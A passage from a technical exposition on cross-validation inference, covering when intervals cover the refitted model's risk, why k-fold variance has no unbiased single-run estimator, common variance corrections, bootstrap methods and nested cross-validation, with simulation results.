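$$\operatorname{Var}\big(R(\hat f_n)\big) \le \frac n2\,r_n^2,$$

which is of smaller order than $\bar\sigma_n^2/n$. The gap between the $k$-fold test error and the algorithm risk then vanishes relative to the standard error, so the two targets are interchangeable.

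This condition is stronger than loss stability, but it often holds when an algorithm minimises the same loss the analyst reports. In the example with normal data and squared error, replacing one example changes the loss by an amount of order $1/n$ but the risk by only about $1/n^{1.5}$, so $n r_n$ tends to zero. With $N = 1{,}000$ and ten folds, the model risk has a standard deviation of 0.0016 and the cross-validation estimate has a standard error of 0.045, so the two targets are practically the same.

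If $n r_n$ does not become small, the variance must include the training and covariance terms, and estimating them requires more than the held-out losses from one run.

### Coverage on particle-physics and flight data

Bayle and colleagues tested their intervals on two large data sets. On the Higgs data, from particle physics, the models classified events using 28 input variables. On the flight data, they predicted a logarithm of the arrival delay from the scheduled duration, distance, departure time and airline. The study used random forests and neural networks on both data sets, plus logistic regression on the Higgs data and ridge regression on the flight data.

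For each of eight sample sizes from 700 to 11,000, the experiment used 500 data sets sampled from the full data and ran 10-fold cross-validation on each. The true risk of every fitted model came from 5 million separate Higgs examples or from the complete flight data. The 95% interval competed with five others:

- the Wald interval from a single split, with 90% of the examples for training and 10% for testing;
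- the cross-validated t interval, which treats the ten fold averages as independent measurements;
- an interval from five repetitions of 2-fold cross-validation;
- a t interval from ten random 90–10 splits, with and without a correction for the overlap between splits.

Each method's target was the average risk of the models it had trained, so the targets differed slightly. The uncorrected interval from random splits covered its target much too rarely on all six combinations of algorithm and data set. The other methods all had coverage near 95%, even with 700 examples. With 500 repetitions, a measured coverage near 95% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the experiment could not detect small shortfalls in coverage.

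The new interval was the narrowest for every algorithm and sample size. The single-split interval was also valid but much wider, because it uses a tenth as many test losses. The within-fold and all-pairs estimates gave almost identical results.

These conditions were favourable because the authors had chosen settings that made the algorithms stable. The trees in the random forests had a single split, and the other models had strong penalties on their coefficients. With deeper trees and a weaker penalty, the intervals for single algorithms remained good, but tests comparing two algorithms produced too many false positives.

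For ridge regression they also tried leave-one-out cross-validation, which would normally mean training as many as 11,000 models. With a matrix identity, the exact leave-one-out results can be computed from a single fit to all the data. The leave-one-out intervals had coverage close to 95% and were almost indistinguishable from the 10-fold ones.

For ridge regression on the flight data, Bayle and colleagues used a 2016 inequality from Celisse and Guedj to compute intervals with guaranteed coverage at every sample size. They were too wide to be useful. With standardised inputs, the narrowest was 90 units wide, 91 times the width of the widest interval from the central limit theorem.

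## Does a cross-validation interval describe the model that will be used?

After cross-validation, analysts usually refit the model to all $N$ examples and use the refitted model, which is not one of the $k$ models whose errors they measured. Its risk $R(\hat f_N)$ can differ from the $k$-fold test error because it learned from more examples and because any two training sets, even overlapping ones, produce somewhat different models. The limit theorem of Bayle and colleagues applies to the $k$-fold test error, so showing that the interval also covers $R(\hat f_N)$ requires a further argument.

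### A theorem about least squares

Suppose $Y = x^\top\theta + \varepsilon$, where $x$ contains $p$ input variables and $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with variance $\omega^2$, independent of $x$. The analyst fits $\theta$ by least squares and reports squared error. Bates and colleagues prove that, given the inputs of all $N$ examples, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the refitted model's risk.

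The proof is short. Write $\hat\theta$ for the coefficients fitted to all $N$ examples. The refitted model's risk depends on the data only through $\hat\theta$:

$$R(\hat f_N) = \omega^2 + (\hat\theta - \theta)^\top \Sigma\,(\hat\theta - \theta), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[XX^\top].$$

The cross-validation estimate depends on the outcomes only through the residuals of the full fit, $Y_i - X_i^\top\hat\theta$. Adding a linear function of the inputs, $x^\top\kappa$, to every outcome shifts the coefficients of each of the $k$ models by exactly $\kappa$, so no held-out error changes. Setting $\kappa = -\hat\theta$ therefore replaces the outcomes with the residuals without changing the estimate. It is a classical result that, with normal noise, the residuals are independent of $\hat\theta$ given the inputs. The cross-validation estimate is therefore also independent of $\hat\theta$ given the inputs.

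Bates and colleagues restate the result using a second data set with the same inputs and freshly drawn outcomes. Cross-validating the second data set would estimate the risk of the model fitted to the first data set exactly as accurately as cross-validating the first data set would.

The argument also applies to bootstrap estimates of the error, to a single split followed by refitting, and to Mallows' $C_p$, which adds to the training error a penalty for the number of coefficients. It does not apply to the error measured on a separate test set, because that error depends directly on $\hat\theta$.

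The inputs could still link the estimate to the risk, since some sets of inputs lead to better models than others. To measure that link, Bates and colleagues split the variance of the model risk:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(R(\hat f_N)\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R(\hat f_N) \mid \text{inputs})\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R(\hat f_N) \mid \text{inputs}]\big).$$

When $p$ and $N$ grow in proportion, with $N > p$ and normal inputs, the variance in the refitted model's risk due to the outcomes is of order $1/N$, while the variance due to the inputs is only of order $1/N^2$. The correlation between the cross-validation estimate and that risk therefore tends to zero.

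With 100 examples and 20 independent standard normal inputs, the refitted model's risk averages $1.25\,\omega^2$. The outcomes contribute a standard deviation of $0.090\,\omega^2$ to it and the inputs $0.010\,\omega^2$. Almost all the luck in the fitted model therefore comes from the outcomes, and the estimate contains no information about that part. For large samples the mean squared error is approximately

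$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R_{\text{cv}} - R(\hat f_N))^2\big] \approx \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat R_{\text{cv}}] - R_N(\mathcal{A})\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat R_{\text{cv}}) + \operatorname{Var}\big(R(\hat f_N)\big).$$

Without the last term, this is the error in estimating the algorithm risk $R_N(\mathcal{A})$. In this sense cross-validation estimates the algorithm risk better than the risk of the model in use. Bates and colleagues stress that an interval for the refitted model is still possible but has to be wider, and their nested cross-validation aims to give it the right width.

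### When the estimate and the risk are not independent

When the number of inputs is fixed, the theorem still holds but has little practical effect. The gap between the model risk and the algorithm risk of least squares shrinks faster than the standard error, so an interval for one is practically an interval for the other.

Outside least squares, the evidence comes mostly from simulations. For logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small correlation between the estimate and the refitted model's risk, though it was larger than for least squares. The estimate was slightly more precise for the algorithm risk than for the model risk.

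A penalty on the coefficients breaks the proof, because a penalised fit does not fully absorb a linear function added to the outcomes. The estimate and the risk can then be correlated, even negatively. Suppose $Y$ is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and a model predicts half the training average, $\bar Y/2$. Its risk is $1 + (1 - \bar Y/2)^2$. For large $N$ the cross-validation estimate is close to $S^2 + \bar Y^2/4$, where $S^2$ is the sample variance. If $\bar Y = 1$ and $S^2 = 1$, both equal 1.25. If $\bar Y = 1.1$ with $S^2$ still 1, the risk falls to 1.20, because the overestimate of the mean partly offsets the shrinkage, but the estimate rises to 1.30. Across data sets, the correlation between the estimate and the risk is about $-1/3$.

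In this example, a 95% interval still covers the refitted model's risk 95% of the time in large samples, because the error $\hat R_{\text{cv}} - R(\hat f_N)$ has a variance of about $3/N$, which is what the usual formula estimates. The interval covers the algorithm risk nearly 98% of the time, because the estimate varies less around that target. A weak or even negative correlation means that the estimate cannot rank models from different training sets, but it does not by itself make the interval's coverage wrong.

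### Training on fewer examples

Each of the $k$ models learns from $N(1-1/k)$ examples, so the cross-validation estimate is usually too high for a model trained on all $N$. For least squares with normal inputs, the algorithm risk with $n$ training examples is

$$R_n(\mathcal{A}) = \omega^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right).$$

With 100 examples, 20 inputs and ten folds, the risk is $1.29\,\omega^2$ for the fold models and $1.25\,\omega^2$ for the refitted one, a gap of about a fifth of the standard error. With 10,000 examples and 2,000 inputs, the gap is still $0.036\,\omega^2$, but the standard error is only $0.018\,\omega^2$, so a nominal 95% interval covers the refitted model's risk only about half the time. Using 100 folds instead of ten would cut the gap to $0.003\,\omega^2$.

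Bates and colleagues distinguish three cases. When the number of parameters is fixed, the bias is typically of order $1/N$ and negligible. When the number of parameters grows in proportion to $N$ and the model uses all the inputs, the bias tends to a constant unless the number of folds also grows. Methods that select a few relevant inputs can behave very differently on a slightly smaller sample, so their bias may be appreciable.

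Refitting after a single split causes the same problem, and Bates and colleagues advise against it in their abstract, although they consider the shortfall in coverage minor in practice. The shortfall depends on the number of inputs and the sample size. With 1,000 examples, 100 inputs and an 800–200 split, refitting lowers the algorithm risk from $1.143\,\omega^2$ to $1.111\,\omega^2$, while the standard error from 200 test examples is $0.114\,\omega^2$. By the normal approximation, the interval covers the refitted model's risk about 93% of the time. With a hundred times as many examples and inputs, the gap stays the same, the standard error falls to a tenth, and coverage drops to about 21%. The misses are on the cautious side, because the refitted model has a lower risk than the interval indicates. Skipping the refit keeps the training-conditional coverage, but in this example the model used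 then has a risk about 3% higher.

For some classifiers, variation between fitted models is a bigger problem than the size of the training set. *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction* (Huang, 2026) studies classifiers that minimise a weighted count of mistakes on the training data. The threshold of such a classifier is typically a distance of order $N^{-1/3}$ from the best one. The overall risk is flat around the best threshold, so it changes only by order $N^{-2/3}$. But moving the threshold trades false positives for false negatives, so each of these rates changes by order $N^{-1/3}$. The false positive rates of the $k$ models therefore differ from that of the refitted model by more than the standard error, which shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$. In large enough samples, a cross-validation interval would almost always miss the refitted model's false positive rate.

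The model's error rate on its own training data comes closer, because it is at least computed with the right threshold. In one of Huang's simulations, with three features and 400 examples per class, the training estimate of the false positive rate was off by 2.3 percentage points on average and the 10-fold estimate by 2.8. For the overall risk, 10-fold cross-validation was better, off by 1.1 points on average against 1.8 for the training estimate.

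### Reusing the training data

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Estimate Out-of-sample Model Performance?*, compare cross-validation with an interval built from the average and standard error of the refitted model's losses on its own $N$ training examples. That average is too low because the model was fitted to those examples, but the interval can still be valid if the bias shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$.

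Whether a cross-validation interval describes the model that will be used depends on how fast the model converges as the number of training examples $N$ grows. Suppose its prediction at a typical input is a distance of order $N^{-\gamma}$ from the prediction it would make with unlimited data. Part of this distance is variation from one training set to another, of order $N^{-\gamma_v}$. The rest is systematic error, such as the error from averaging over neighbours that are too far away. The larger part determines $\gamma$. The expected loss is flat near the best prediction, so a distance $d$ raises the risk by order $d^2$. Training error is too optimistic only because of the variation, the part that reflects adaptation to particular examples. Training on fewer examples increases both parts, so the bias of $k$-fold cross-validation depends on $\gamma$.

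| Interval for the refitted model | Bias | Valid in large samples if |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | too low, order $N^{-2\gamma_v}$ | $\gamma_v > 1/4$ |
| $k$-fold cross-validation, fixed $k$ | too high, order $N^{-2\gamma}$ | $\gamma > 1/4$ |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | too high, smaller than $1/N$ | the assumptions below hold |

Iyengar and colleagues assume a fixed number of inputs, a smooth loss, and an algorithm whose predictions change by less than order $1/\sqrt N$ when it loses one training example. Parametric models have $\gamma = 1/2$, so all three intervals are valid for them. Random forests and nearest-neighbour methods usually converge more slowly. Their experiments measured the coverage of nominal 90% intervals over 500 repetitions, with the following results at the largest sample sizes:

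| Model | Examples | Training error | 5-fold | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 4,800 | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Nearest neighbours, about $N^{2/3}$ of them | 9,600 | 88% | 61% | 88% |
| Random forest | 9,600 | 85% | 42% | 90% |
| Nearest neighbours, about $N^{1/4}$ of them (portfolio choice) | 9,600 | 0% | 66% | 89% |

More data lowered the forest's 5-fold coverage, to 66% at 2,400 examples, because the bias shrank more slowly than the interval's width.

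Iyengar and colleagues conclude that $k$-fold cross-validation never outperforms the training error, but this conclusion is about rates, and the two can still perform very differently in practice. In the last row of the table, both intervals are invalid in theory and have biases of the same order, yet the 5-fold interval covered the true value two thirds of the time and the training-error interval never did. A regression that copies the outcome of the single nearest neighbour would have a training error of zero, so its training-error interval would be a single point. Iyengar and colleagues also advise caution in high-dimensional problems and when choosing among models, and note that the pessimism of $k$-fold cross-validation may be preferable where the stakes are high.

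Their smoothness condition rules out 0-1 loss. For classifiers that minimise the number of mistakes, Huang instead corrects the training error. The method splits the data as in cross-validation and calculates the gap between each fold model's training error and its held-out error. This gap is of order $N^{-2/3}$ and the fold models are trained on smaller samples, so Huang multiplies the average gap by $((k-1)/k)^{2/3}$ and adds the result to the refitted model's training error. With two folds, the factor is 0.63, so a gap of 10 percentage points becomes a correction of 6.3 points. The recommended version repeats 2-fold splitting 16 times.

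In the simulation with 400 examples per class, the corrected false positive rate was off by 2.0 points on average, and the 95% upper bounds had coverage between 93.9% and 94.5%, but coverage fell as low as 86.5% with 100 examples per class and six features. The exponent $2/3$ is specific to this kind of classifier. The right factor is $(k-1)/k$ for many smooth parametric models, but it is unknown for many complex algorithms.

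### Intervals from a single logistic fit

Logistic regression has enough structure to correct the optimism without refitting at all. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, target the log-loss and the Brier loss (the squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 outcome) of the model fitted to all $N$ patients. The fitted model gives each patient a score $\hat\eta_i$, which the logistic function $s$ turns into a probability $s(\hat\eta_i)$. In the training data this score is too close to the patient's own outcome, so the method moves it back:

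$$\tilde\eta_i = \hat\eta_i + \hat\lambda\,\big(s(\hat\eta_i) - Y_i\big).$$

If $\hat\lambda = 2$, a patient with outcome 1 and a fitted probability of 0.90 gets an adjusted probability of 0.88. One number $\hat\lambda$ serves all patients, and it solves

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{\hat\lambda\, d_i}{1+\hat\lambda\, d_i} = \frac pN, \qquad d_i = s(\hat\eta_i)\big(1-s(\hat\eta_i)\big).$$

More predictors per patient therefore mean a larger correction. The estimated loss is the average loss at the adjusted scores.

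The adjusted losses are dependent because they all use the same fit and the same $\hat\lambda$. Park and Lee add a variance term to account for this. They prove that the resulting interval is asymptotically exact when the predictors are normal, the logistic model is correct, and $p/N$ tends to a positive constant small enough for the fit to exist. They also allow some designs with binary or skewed predictors. In simulations with 1,000 or 2,000 patients, 95% intervals covered the fitted model's own loss 93.0% to 96.6% of the time. Without the extra variance term, coverage was as low as 75%.

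The assumptions matter in practice. Park and Lee simulated outcomes from a model with 34 predictors fitted to records of hospital patients. With 170 patients, the interval's coverage was 77.1%, and 42 of the 1,000 samples had no finite fit because the predictors separated the two outcomes perfectly.

For such cases they use a ridge penalty with bounded features. This version takes one step of Newton's method from the full fit to approximate the score each patient would have had if left out. Even if the logistic model is wrong, the interval's coverage is asymptotically exact when the number of features grows more slowly than $N^{2/3}$ and the features and losses meet some conditions. With 170 patients and 18 features, coverage in the same experiment was 95.4%. On repeated samples from two clinical data sets, it ranged from 94.8% to 96.1%. The usual interval from 10-fold cross-validation did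 almost as well. On the smaller of the two data sets, it covered the refitted model's log-loss 93.0% of the time with 100 patients and 93.8% with 200.

The popular bootstrap correction did much worse. It refits the model to resampled patients, uses the refits to estimate the optimism of the training error, and shifts an interval by that estimate. When the number of predictors grows in proportion to the sample size, the interval narrows around the wrong value, and its coverage can tend to zero. In a simulation of an unpenalised model with a weak signal and one predictor for every ten patients, its coverage of the Brier loss was 8% with 600 patients and 0% with 1,200.

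### Intervals for a model that skipped some examples

Another option is to skip the final refit on all the data and improve the interval for a model that did not train on every example. *Confidence Limits for Prediction Performance* (Rink, 2025) develops the method of Rink and Brannath for an analyst who uses cross-validation to find promising settings, refits models with those settings to the whole learning set, and picks the best model on a separate evaluation set. The lower confidence limit applies to the selected model itself, as long as the analyst does not refit it to the evaluation examples.

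The lower limit comes from bootstrap tilting, which gives more weight to the evaluation examples that the model got wrong and so lowers its weighted accuracy. The method increases that weight until the observed accuracy would be improbably high under the weighted distribution. The weighted accuracy at that point is the lower limit. Correcting for the choice among candidates requires a stricter threshold for "improbably high". The method fails if a model makes no mistakes, because reweighting identical results changes nothing, and the analyst then needs something like the Clopper–Pearson limit.

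Rink proves that the coverage of the tilting limits converges to the nominal level. In 5,000 simulated data sets for each method, 95% tilting limits for classification accuracy had coverage of 95.24% for models fitted with the Lasso and 95.32% for random forests. Wald limits for a single model chosen beforehand by cross-validation had coverage of 92.84% and 93.48%. In another experiment, Rink kept one learning set of 360 examples fixed and drew 100,000 evaluation sets of 40. The tilting limits kept their coverage for the individual models, but two limits based on cross-validation did not. The comparison was not quite equal, because the cross-validation methods had to retrain on every sample, and Rink could fix only their chosen penalty, not the fitted coefficients.

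Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, also target the model from one specified split, but they use the results of other random splits to sharpen its estimate. They treat the true risks of the models from all the splits as draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. If the chosen model has a test error $\hat R_0$ with standard error $s$, and $\hat\mu$ is the average test error over all splits, their simpler estimate is

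$$\frac{\hat R_0/s^2 + \hat\mu/\tau^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\tau^2}.$$

The more the models from different splits differ, the more weight the estimate gives to the chosen model's own test error rather than to the average. If the chosen model's test error is 12% with a standard error of 3 points, the average is 9% and $\tau = 1$ point, the estimate is 9.3%.

This simple formula treats $\hat\mu$ as known, although all the splits reuse the same $N$ examples. A Bayesian version accounts for the uncertainty in $\mu$ and the overlap between test sets. It still assumes the true risks are independent draws, which is only an approximation for models with overlapping training sets. With 150 simulated examples and 50 inputs, its 95% intervals covered the chosen model's squared error 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the split, and the model's AUC 85% to 93% of the time.

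Pan and colleagues also predicted hourly bicycle rentals with a random forest, using 300 records for the analysis and 17,079 others to measure the true error. Coverage was between 93% and 96%. With 80 training and 220 test examples, the true squared error was 17,665. The single-split estimate was off by 2,050 on average, the average over splits by 2,040, and the two combined estimates by 1,925 and 1,940, so combining reduced the estimation error by about 6%.

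## Which variance estimates account for retraining?

The width of the usual cross-validation interval depends on the spread of the held-out losses. A new data set would also produce new models, which would shift many of these losses together. The interval does not need to account for this shift when its target is the $k$-fold test error, which changes with the models. Intervals for the algorithm risk or the refitted model's risk often need a larger variance.

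### One variance and two covariances

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed that three numbers determine the variance of a $k$-fold estimate. The examples are i.i.d., so every held-out loss has the same variance $v$. Any two losses from the same fold have the same covariance $c_{\text{in}}$, and any two from different folds have the same covariance $c_{\text{out}}$. Each example shares its fold with $N/k - 1$ others, and the remaining $N - N/k$ are in other folds. Therefore

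$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_{\text{cv}}) = \frac{v}{N} + \frac{N/k - 1}{N}\,c_{\text{in}} + \frac{N - N/k}{N}\,c_{\text{out}}.$$

Two examples in the same fold are tested on the same model, and $c_{\text{in}}$ is the variance of that model's risk across training sets. For two examples in different folds, $c_{\text{out}}$ arises because their models share training data and because each example affects the model that tests the other.

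The covariances are tiny but there are very many of them. Take the earlier model that predicts exponential waiting times with their training average, with absolute error as the reported loss. With 1,000 examples and ten folds, $v$ is about 0.459, $c_{\text{in}}$ about 0.00008 and $c_{\text{out}}$ about 0.00035. The variance of the estimate is then

$$0.000459 + 0.000008 + 0.000311 = 0.000778.$$

The correlation between two losses from different folds is below 0.001, but each loss can be paired with 900 losses in other folds, so the covariances account for 41% of the variance.

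Many researchers instead compute a standard error from the $k$ fold averages as if these were independent. Any two fold averages have covariance $c_{\text{out}}$, which increases the variance of their overall mean but reduces the spread between them. If $V_{\text{fold}}$ is the variance of one fold average, the usual formula estimates $(V_{\text{fold}} - c_{\text{out}})/k$, while the true variance is $V_{\text{fold}}/k + (1 - 1/k)\,c_{\text{out}}$. The estimate is therefore too low by $c_{\text{out}}$ on average. In the waiting-time example, it averages 0.000432 instead of 0.000778. Yousef (2019), in *Estimating the standard error of cross-validation-based estimators of classifier performance*, analyses this bias and notes that $c_{\text{out}}$ appeared to shrink in inverse proportion to the sample size in Bengio and Grandvalet's simulations. The variance shrinks at the same rate, so more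 data does not remove the shortfall relative to the variance.

### Why one run gives no unbiased estimate

Estimating $v$, $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ would solve the problem, but one run does not contain enough information to do it. Let $\mu$ be the mean of a held-out loss, which is the algorithm risk at the fold models' training size. The squares and products of the losses have expectations

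$$\mathbb{E}[L_i^2] = v + \mu^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[L_iL_j] = c_{\text{in}} + \mu^2 \;\text{(same fold)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[L_iL_j] = c_{\text{out}} + \mu^2 \;\text{(different folds)}.$$

An estimate that is unbiased for every distribution would have to be a weighted sum of the averages of these three quantities. To get $v$, $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ in the right proportions, the weights must be $1/N$, $(N/k-1)/N$ and $(N-N/k)/N$. These weights add up to 1, so the sum, which equals $\hat R_{\text{cv}}^2$, has expectation $\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_{\text{cv}}) + \mu^2$. Removing $\mu^2$ would require weights that add up to 0.

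Suppose an unlucky draw of the data raises all 1,000 held-out losses by the same amount. From that run alone, you cannot tell whether the losses are higher because of the draw or because the prediction problem is harder.

The theorem rules out only an unbiased estimate that works for every distribution, so biased estimates remain possible, as do estimates that are consistent under assumptions such as stability. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) lists several biased estimates and reports the same impossibility for repeated random splits.

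More independent data would remove the problem. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) uses at least two independent replications of the whole cross-validation procedure. The variance of their results is easy to estimate, but the precision depends on the number of replications. With ten normally distributed results, the standard deviation of the variance estimate is 47% of the true variance.

An analyst with one data set can get two independent estimates of $\mu$ by training each model on less of the data. The product of these estimates is an unbiased estimate of $\mu^2$. If each model trains on $g$ examples, the two estimates need separate groups of at least $g+1$ examples, so $g$ must be less than half of $N$. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) studies the design that averages over every possible choice of $g$ training examples and one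 test example, and identifies when the variance of that average has an unbiased estimate. Ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples trains each model on 900, so any two training sets overlap.

Dietterich, and later Nadeau and Bengio, proposed running cross-validation separately on two halves of the data. Bates and colleagues expect the resulting standard error to be much too large, because each model trains on less than half the sample. Austern and Zhou's variance estimate also uses half the data, but it repeats leave-one-out cross-validation many times, which is too slow for most algorithms.

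### The part that comes from training

O'Connell and Speiser separate the variance due to testing from the variance due to training, which the three covariance numbers do not. To first order, their variance matches the one in Austern and Zhou's limit theorem, $(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho)/N$, where $\sigma_1^2$ is the validation term, $\sigma_2^2$ is the training term and $\rho$ is the covariance between an example's contributions in these two roles. Their full identity is exact at every sample size and adds nonnegative terms for the joint effects of two or more examples.

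Their analysis also gives Bengio and Grandvalet's covariances a direct meaning. Any two fold models share $N(1-2/k)$ of their $n$ training examples, and to first order

$$c_{\text{in}} \approx \frac{\sigma_2^2}{n}, \qquad c_{\text{out}} \approx \frac{N(1-2/k)}{n^2}\,\sigma_2^2 + \frac{2\rho}{n}.$$

The two covariance terms together contribute $(\sigma_2^2 + 2\rho)/N$ to the variance, whatever the number of folds. According to O'Connell and Speiser, the almost complete overlap between leave-one-out training sets does not raise the first-order variance, and leave-one-out usually has the smallest variance of any $k$-fold scheme. Textbooks often warn that this overlap gives leave-one-out a high variance.

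The training and covariance terms vanish in large samples when the analyst reports the same smooth loss that the model minimises, such as log-loss for logistic regression. They generally remain for the Brier score of a logistic regression, unless the fit also minimises the Brier score in the limit. A correctly specified logistic model does, because its predictions converge to the true probabilities.

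O'Connell and Speiser checked their identity with a kernel smoother, which predicts a weighted average of the outcomes of nearby examples. They kept the width of the neighbourhood fixed, so even with unlimited data the predictions were smoother than the true probabilities and did not minimise the Brier score. For that score, the training and covariance terms made up 45% of the first-order variance, so an interval that leaves them out is about three quarters as wide as it should be. In large samples, it would cover the algorithm risk about 85% of the time instead of 95%.

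Across 51 combinations of metric, design and sample size, the variance over 100,000 simulated data sets ranged from 0.8% below to 6% above the prediction that included the joint effects of pairs of examples. The first-order formula, which omits these effects, was off by as much as 23%. The samples had 250 to 1,000 examples and only two input variables. Joint effects may be larger for less stable methods.

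### What the common estimates measure

The sample variance of the held-out losses, whether within-fold or all-pairs, captures only the validation term. An interval for the algorithm risk that uses this variance omits $\sigma_2^2 + 2\rho$, so it is too wide if that sum is negative.

LeDell and colleagues' 2015 method for the cross-validated AUC, a metric that compares pairs of examples, also estimates only the validation term, because it treats each fold's model as fixed. It adapts the approach behind DeLong's formula. O'Connell and Speiser point out that the usual reason for ignoring retraining does not apply to the AUC, because it counts correctly ranked pairs and is not a smooth loss that the model could have minimised.

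Another common design splits the data at random $S$ times, for instance into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and averages the $S$ test errors. The test errors are correlated because the splits reuse the same examples. If their common variance is $u$ and their correlation is $c$, their average has variance $u\,(c + (1-c)/S)$. Their sample variance $s^2$ estimates only $u(1-c)$, so the analyst has to multiply it by

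$$\frac1S + \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, set the correlation $c$ between two test errors equal to $q$, the fraction of examples used for testing. This value is correct if only the choice of test examples matters. Two random test sets of $qN$ examples share $q^2N$ on average, so their test errors have covariance $\sigma_1^2/N$. Each test error has variance $\sigma_1^2/(qN)$, so the correlation is $q$. For ten 90–10 splits, the variance factor is $1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211$ instead of $1/10$, which makes the interval 1.45 times as wide.

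Nadeau and Bengio wanted to account for the choice of training set, which most significance tests in machine learning ignored. Their correction fully achieves this only in special cases. With $p = 1-q$, O'Connell and Speiser show that it is right to first order only if

$$2p\rho = (q-p)\,\sigma_2^2.$$

The condition holds when both $\sigma_2^2$ and $\rho$ are zero, and then there is no retraining variance to correct for. Otherwise the corrected variance may be too small or too large.

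Random splits also waste information. With ten 90–10 splits, about 35% of the examples are never in a test set, while others are in several. In the waiting-time example, the average over ten random splits has 50% more variance than the 10-fold estimate, though both require fitting ten models.

Repeating $k$-fold cross-validation with new random folds and reporting the spread of the results is also common, but the spread is not a standard error. Every repetition uses the same $N$ examples. If $R$ repetitions are averaged, O'Connell and Speiser show that

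$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average of } R \text{ runs}) = \text{sampling variance} + \frac{\text{split noise}}{R},$$

where the sampling variance comes from drawing the data and the split noise from dividing them into folds. The spread between runs estimates only the split noise. In the earlier example with normal data and squared error, repeated 10-fold runs on one data set of 1,000 examples differ by a standard deviation of about 0.001, while the true standard error is 0.045. An interval of 1.96 such standard deviations on either side would contain the algorithm risk about 3% of the time.

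### Bootstrapping the whole procedure

To include retraining, an analyst can resample the data and repeat the training and testing on each resample, but this takes a lot of computing time. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) notes that analysts often average several hundred random splits to get one stable estimate. Repeating this for several hundred bootstrap samples would take on the order of 100,000 model fits.

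Cai and colleagues use only some of those splits per bootstrap sample and remove the extra noise afterwards. They describe the result of split $s$ in bootstrap sample $b$ with a random effects model:

$$\hat R_{bs} = \mu + A_b + \varepsilon_{bs}.$$

Here $A_b$ is the effect of the bootstrap sample and $\varepsilon_{bs}$ is the random effect of the split. If each bootstrap sample has $S$ splits, the variance of the sample averages is $\operatorname{Var}(A_b) + \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_{bs})/S$. The analyst can estimate $\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_{bs})$ from the differences between splits of the same bootstrap sample, then subtract $\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_{bs})/S$ to estimate $\operatorname{Var}(A_b)$, the variance of interest.

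The interval is for the algorithm risk, and the metric does not have to be an average of losses. One application in the paper is a model that recommends a treatment, judged by the benefit among patients for whom the model recommended it.

O'Connell and Speiser confirm that the bootstrap variance includes the training and covariance terms. It omits joint effects of several examples and the extra variance of an estimate based on only a few random splits. The method also assumes that training responds to each example in the same way whether or not the examples are reweighted, and it still takes thousands of fits to make its own random error small. O'Connell and Speiser suggest instead simulating new data sets from an estimated population and rerunning the procedure on each with the same folds. That would reproduce every component of the variance if the estimated population is accurate.

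The waiting-time example shows how far apart the estimates can be. The table gives the average of each variance estimate in large samples, multiplied by $N$, next to the true variance of the corresponding error estimate around the algorithm risk:

| Variance estimate | Average × $N$ | True variance × $N$ | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample variance of the 10-fold losses | 0.459 | 0.778 | 59% |
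| Spread of the ten fold averages | 0.432 | 0.778 | 56% |
| Spread of repeated 10-fold runs | near 0 | 0.778 | near 0% |
| Ten random 90–10 splits, uncorrected | 0.389 | 1.166 | 33% |
| Ten random 90–10 splits, Nadeau and Bengio's correction | 0.821 | 1.166 | 70% |
| Bootstrap of the whole procedure | 0.778 | 0.778 | 100% |

The sample variance of the losses, Nadeau and Bengio's correction, and the bootstrap would all capture the full variance in large samples if the example had used squared error, which the training average minimises.

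### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues instead aim to estimate the risk of the model fitted to all the data. They call their method nested cross-validation, a name also used for a common way of tuning a model's settings, with one loop for tuning and another for testing. In their method, the extra loop measures how far cross-validation estimates typically are from the true risk.

Suppose the analyst sets aside one fold of $m = N/k$ examples. From the other examples alone, the analyst computes a cross-validation estimate $\hat E_{\text{in}}$ and fits one model $\tilde f$ to all of them. Let $\hat E_{\text{out}}$ be the average loss of $\tilde f$ on the fold that was set aside. The quantity of interest is the mean squared error of $\hat E_{\text{in}}$ as an estimate of $R(\tilde f)$. Nobody can observe $R(\tilde f)$, but the analyst can observe the difference between $\hat E_{\text{in}}$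 and $\hat E_{\text{out}}$. Expanding its square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat E_{\text{in}} - \hat E_{\text{out}})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat E_{\text{in}} - R(\tilde f))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat E_{\text{out}} - R(\tilde f))^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat E_{\text{in}} - R(\tilde f))(\hat E_{\text{out}} - R(\tilde f))\big].$$

Once the examples outside the fold are fixed, so are $\hat E_{\text{in}}$ and $R(\tilde f)$. The fold is then an ordinary test set for $\tilde f$, so $\hat E_{\text{out}}$ has mean $R(\tilde f)$ and the last term is zero. Rearranging gives what Bates and colleagues call the holdout identity:

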